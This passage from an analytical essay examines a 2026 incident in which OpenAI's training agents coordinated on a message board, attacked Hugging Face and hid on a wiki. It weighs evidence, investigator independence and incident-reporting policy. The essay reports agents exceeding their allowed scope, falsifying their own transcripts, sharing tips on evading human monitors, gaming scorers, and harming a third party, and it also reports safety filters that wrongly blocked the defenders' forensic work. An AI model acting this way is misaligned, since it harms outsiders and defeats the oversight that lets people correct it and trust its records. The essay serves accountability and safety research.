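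The hierarchy may still have played a part that is not on record. The staff observed the agents' behavior in May and June, but the danger to other companies was an inference from it. Somebody who ranks evidence strictly could accept that the agents were exchanging notes but dismiss a possible attack on an outsider as speculation because none had happened yet. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's staff reasoned this way, but people can easily ignore a warning that looks weak next to strong evidence of what is already happening.

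We also depend on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew. Its outside investigators did not examine the training incidents in May or how the company had responded to the alerts. In terms of the six ranks, the most important evidence about these failures comes from an interested party and has not been independently verified. OpenAI published details that embarrass it, which makes its account more believable, but it could still have left out a warning.

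### One set of logs, three readings

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

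The facts were no longer in much doubt, but people still disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the secret code that proved success on any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

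METR's explanation fits the timing better, because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. Both motives may have been present among 700 agents, and some probably joined because others had. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that accepted that the attack was out of scope, then noted that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

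The investigation had serious limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so it gave much of the work to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR writes that the deletions did not affect its conclusions except where noted. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. METR says that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

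METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so even the logs were not a perfect record. The changes were always small in scale and made the record show one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators who put observation first need to ask whether the agents could have altered the evidence.

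Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, takes a much darker view of the same events. In lectures given in a personal capacity, he argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to take power from people would. According to an introduction to the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high, but says that any probability is a subjective opinion because no model or set of comparable cases can supply one.

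The two essayists in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted on their own initiative. They argue that the agents learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. OpenAI's figures support much of this. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that in one training run its agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for doing so.

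Christiano accepts a similar account of the cause. He thinks training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. We would therefore expect early behaviour like this whether or not learned cheating can grow into an attempt at takeover. The likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1, so the logs can't settle the dispute. The attack is much stronger evidence against a third belief, that hundreds of separate agents could not organise themselves for days without being asked.

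The essayists and Christiano disagree about whether ordinary fixes will work. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. That supports the essayists, who see the problem as one of training and containment. Christiano warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that happened here, the reduction could mean that the misconduct had become harder to detect. Researchers could check by giving the corrected models unfamiliar tests, although a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

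The other incidents don't fit either view neatly. On the wiki, agents made backup pages when the moderator began deleting theirs, and shared tips on hiding from human monitors. This comes closer to treating people as obstacles than anything Christiano describes at Hugging Face. It is weak evidence of hostility, however, because people on ordinary forums also repost messages that a moderator removes. Lu and Bengio describe a case that ABC News had reported, which happened outside any test. An Australian asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another person's place. The harm was small, but the agent had not been given an impossible task, and no developer was trying to push it to its limits.

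### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who investigated the attack, drew a broader lesson from it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post on her personal blog (Cotra, 2026). She thinks producing more and better evidence matters more now than the outside verification of AI companies' safety claims that many people want. An auditor can verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong, such as "the test had no connection to the internet". Most company claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for that, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

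She proposes evidence transparency, in which investigators publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She expects three benefits. Companies could learn competitors' methods in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company staff from moving quickly, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and publish only a reassuring verdict.

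A ranking of evidence also has to account for whether the evidence is public. The six-rank list puts independently verified evidence second, but a reader who sees only that label has to trust whoever did the checking. If the evidence is public, she can see what it supports. OpenAI and METR disagreed about the agents' motive, and we can compare their explanations because METR published its reasons.

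Cotra says that METR went a long way towards this standard, and that a careful reader's interpretation of its report is about as good as hers. That seems to overstate how much a reader can check. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, plus paraphrases of some others. METR did not publish the prompts it had given to its own AI analysts. A sceptic can follow the argument about motive, but can't search the 1,300 transcripts for agents that don't fit it.

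Her priority is still right for most of these incidents. An auditor checking OpenAI's public safety claims in June might have found them all accurate and learned nothing about the message board, because OpenAI had made no claim about it. Someone had to read the logs to find it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

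Investigators can only examine incidents they know about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. By that definition, OpenAI's staff had an incident to report in May, before anyone outside the company had been harmed. After the wiki story, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases, as Gizmodo reported, and promised a framework within weeks. Watchdogs want a legal duty to report instead, because most existing laws would not have covered the wiki incident.

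### The cost of acting on unverified reports

OpenAI has moved some way toward stopping work on unverified warnings. Under its new procedure, the most severe alerts from its monitors go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the people making that prediction already knew what to look for.

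Such a rule wastes a lot of time if false alarms are common. Suppose the monitors raise ten severe alerts a week about one training run, staff dismiss half of them in time, and each of the others stops the run for six hours. The run loses 30 hours, or nearly 18% of the week. Staff who lose that much time will be tempted to call doubtful alerts false, which will weaken the protection even if the rule stays the same. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem with the long-running model. Its first monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it since to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

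False alarms can also hinder the response to a real attack. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the break-in, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. The filters apparently could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese model that had been released for anyone to run.

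Outside reports bring different errors. After the wiki story, volunteers searched the web for more traces of agents, and Reuters reported at least ten further sites. Many of these finds may be sound, but automated posts are common online and can be mistaken for a company's agents. Suppose volunteers examine 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 10 contain a company's stray agents. If they recognise nine of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will report about 58 sites, and only about 15% of the reports will be right. A company that stopped work after each report would usually be responding to a false alarm.

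Once published, a mistake can spread. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has machine-written entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers the same event, together with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries could conclude that there were three takeovers of a German wiki over three years, when there was only one, in 2026. The three entries repeat the same story without independently confirming it, so they should count as one report.

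Early reports can also blame the wrong people. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face published a cautious first notice, added detail on 27 July and corrected its account of other organisations' roles on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers, for example, had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. A regulator that had penalised them before the correction would have had more to undo than a published report.

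Leaks are harder to judge because they can inform the public but also reveal something that ought to stay private for a while. The public knows that OpenAI's officials knew about the wiki before the researchers published only because people were willing to talk to Reuters. But on 6 July OpenAI told the maker of its shared internal service about a flaw that agents had used. If an employee had posted the details online the day before, criminals could have attacked other users of the software before the maker could repair it. The employee could have given the same warning, with much less danger, in a confidential report to a regulator.

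The accounts of these four incidents include no fabricated report, but the agents' actions showed how easy it would be to make one. They altered their own transcripts, and on the wiki they discussed impersonating its moderators. A rival company or a prankster could open accounts with names like "OpenAIResearcher" and fake a convincing conspiracy. If such a page were enough to halt a company's training, somebody would probably write one.

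The company can usually check a report much more easily than anyone else. OpenAI could search its own records for visits to a suspicious site, whereas Nightingale's researchers had to infer the owner from names and traffic. Requiring a company to investigate a plausible report and answer it within a few days would therefore disrupt its work far less than requiring it to stop work each time. OpenAI would also have had to answer a direct question about the wiki.
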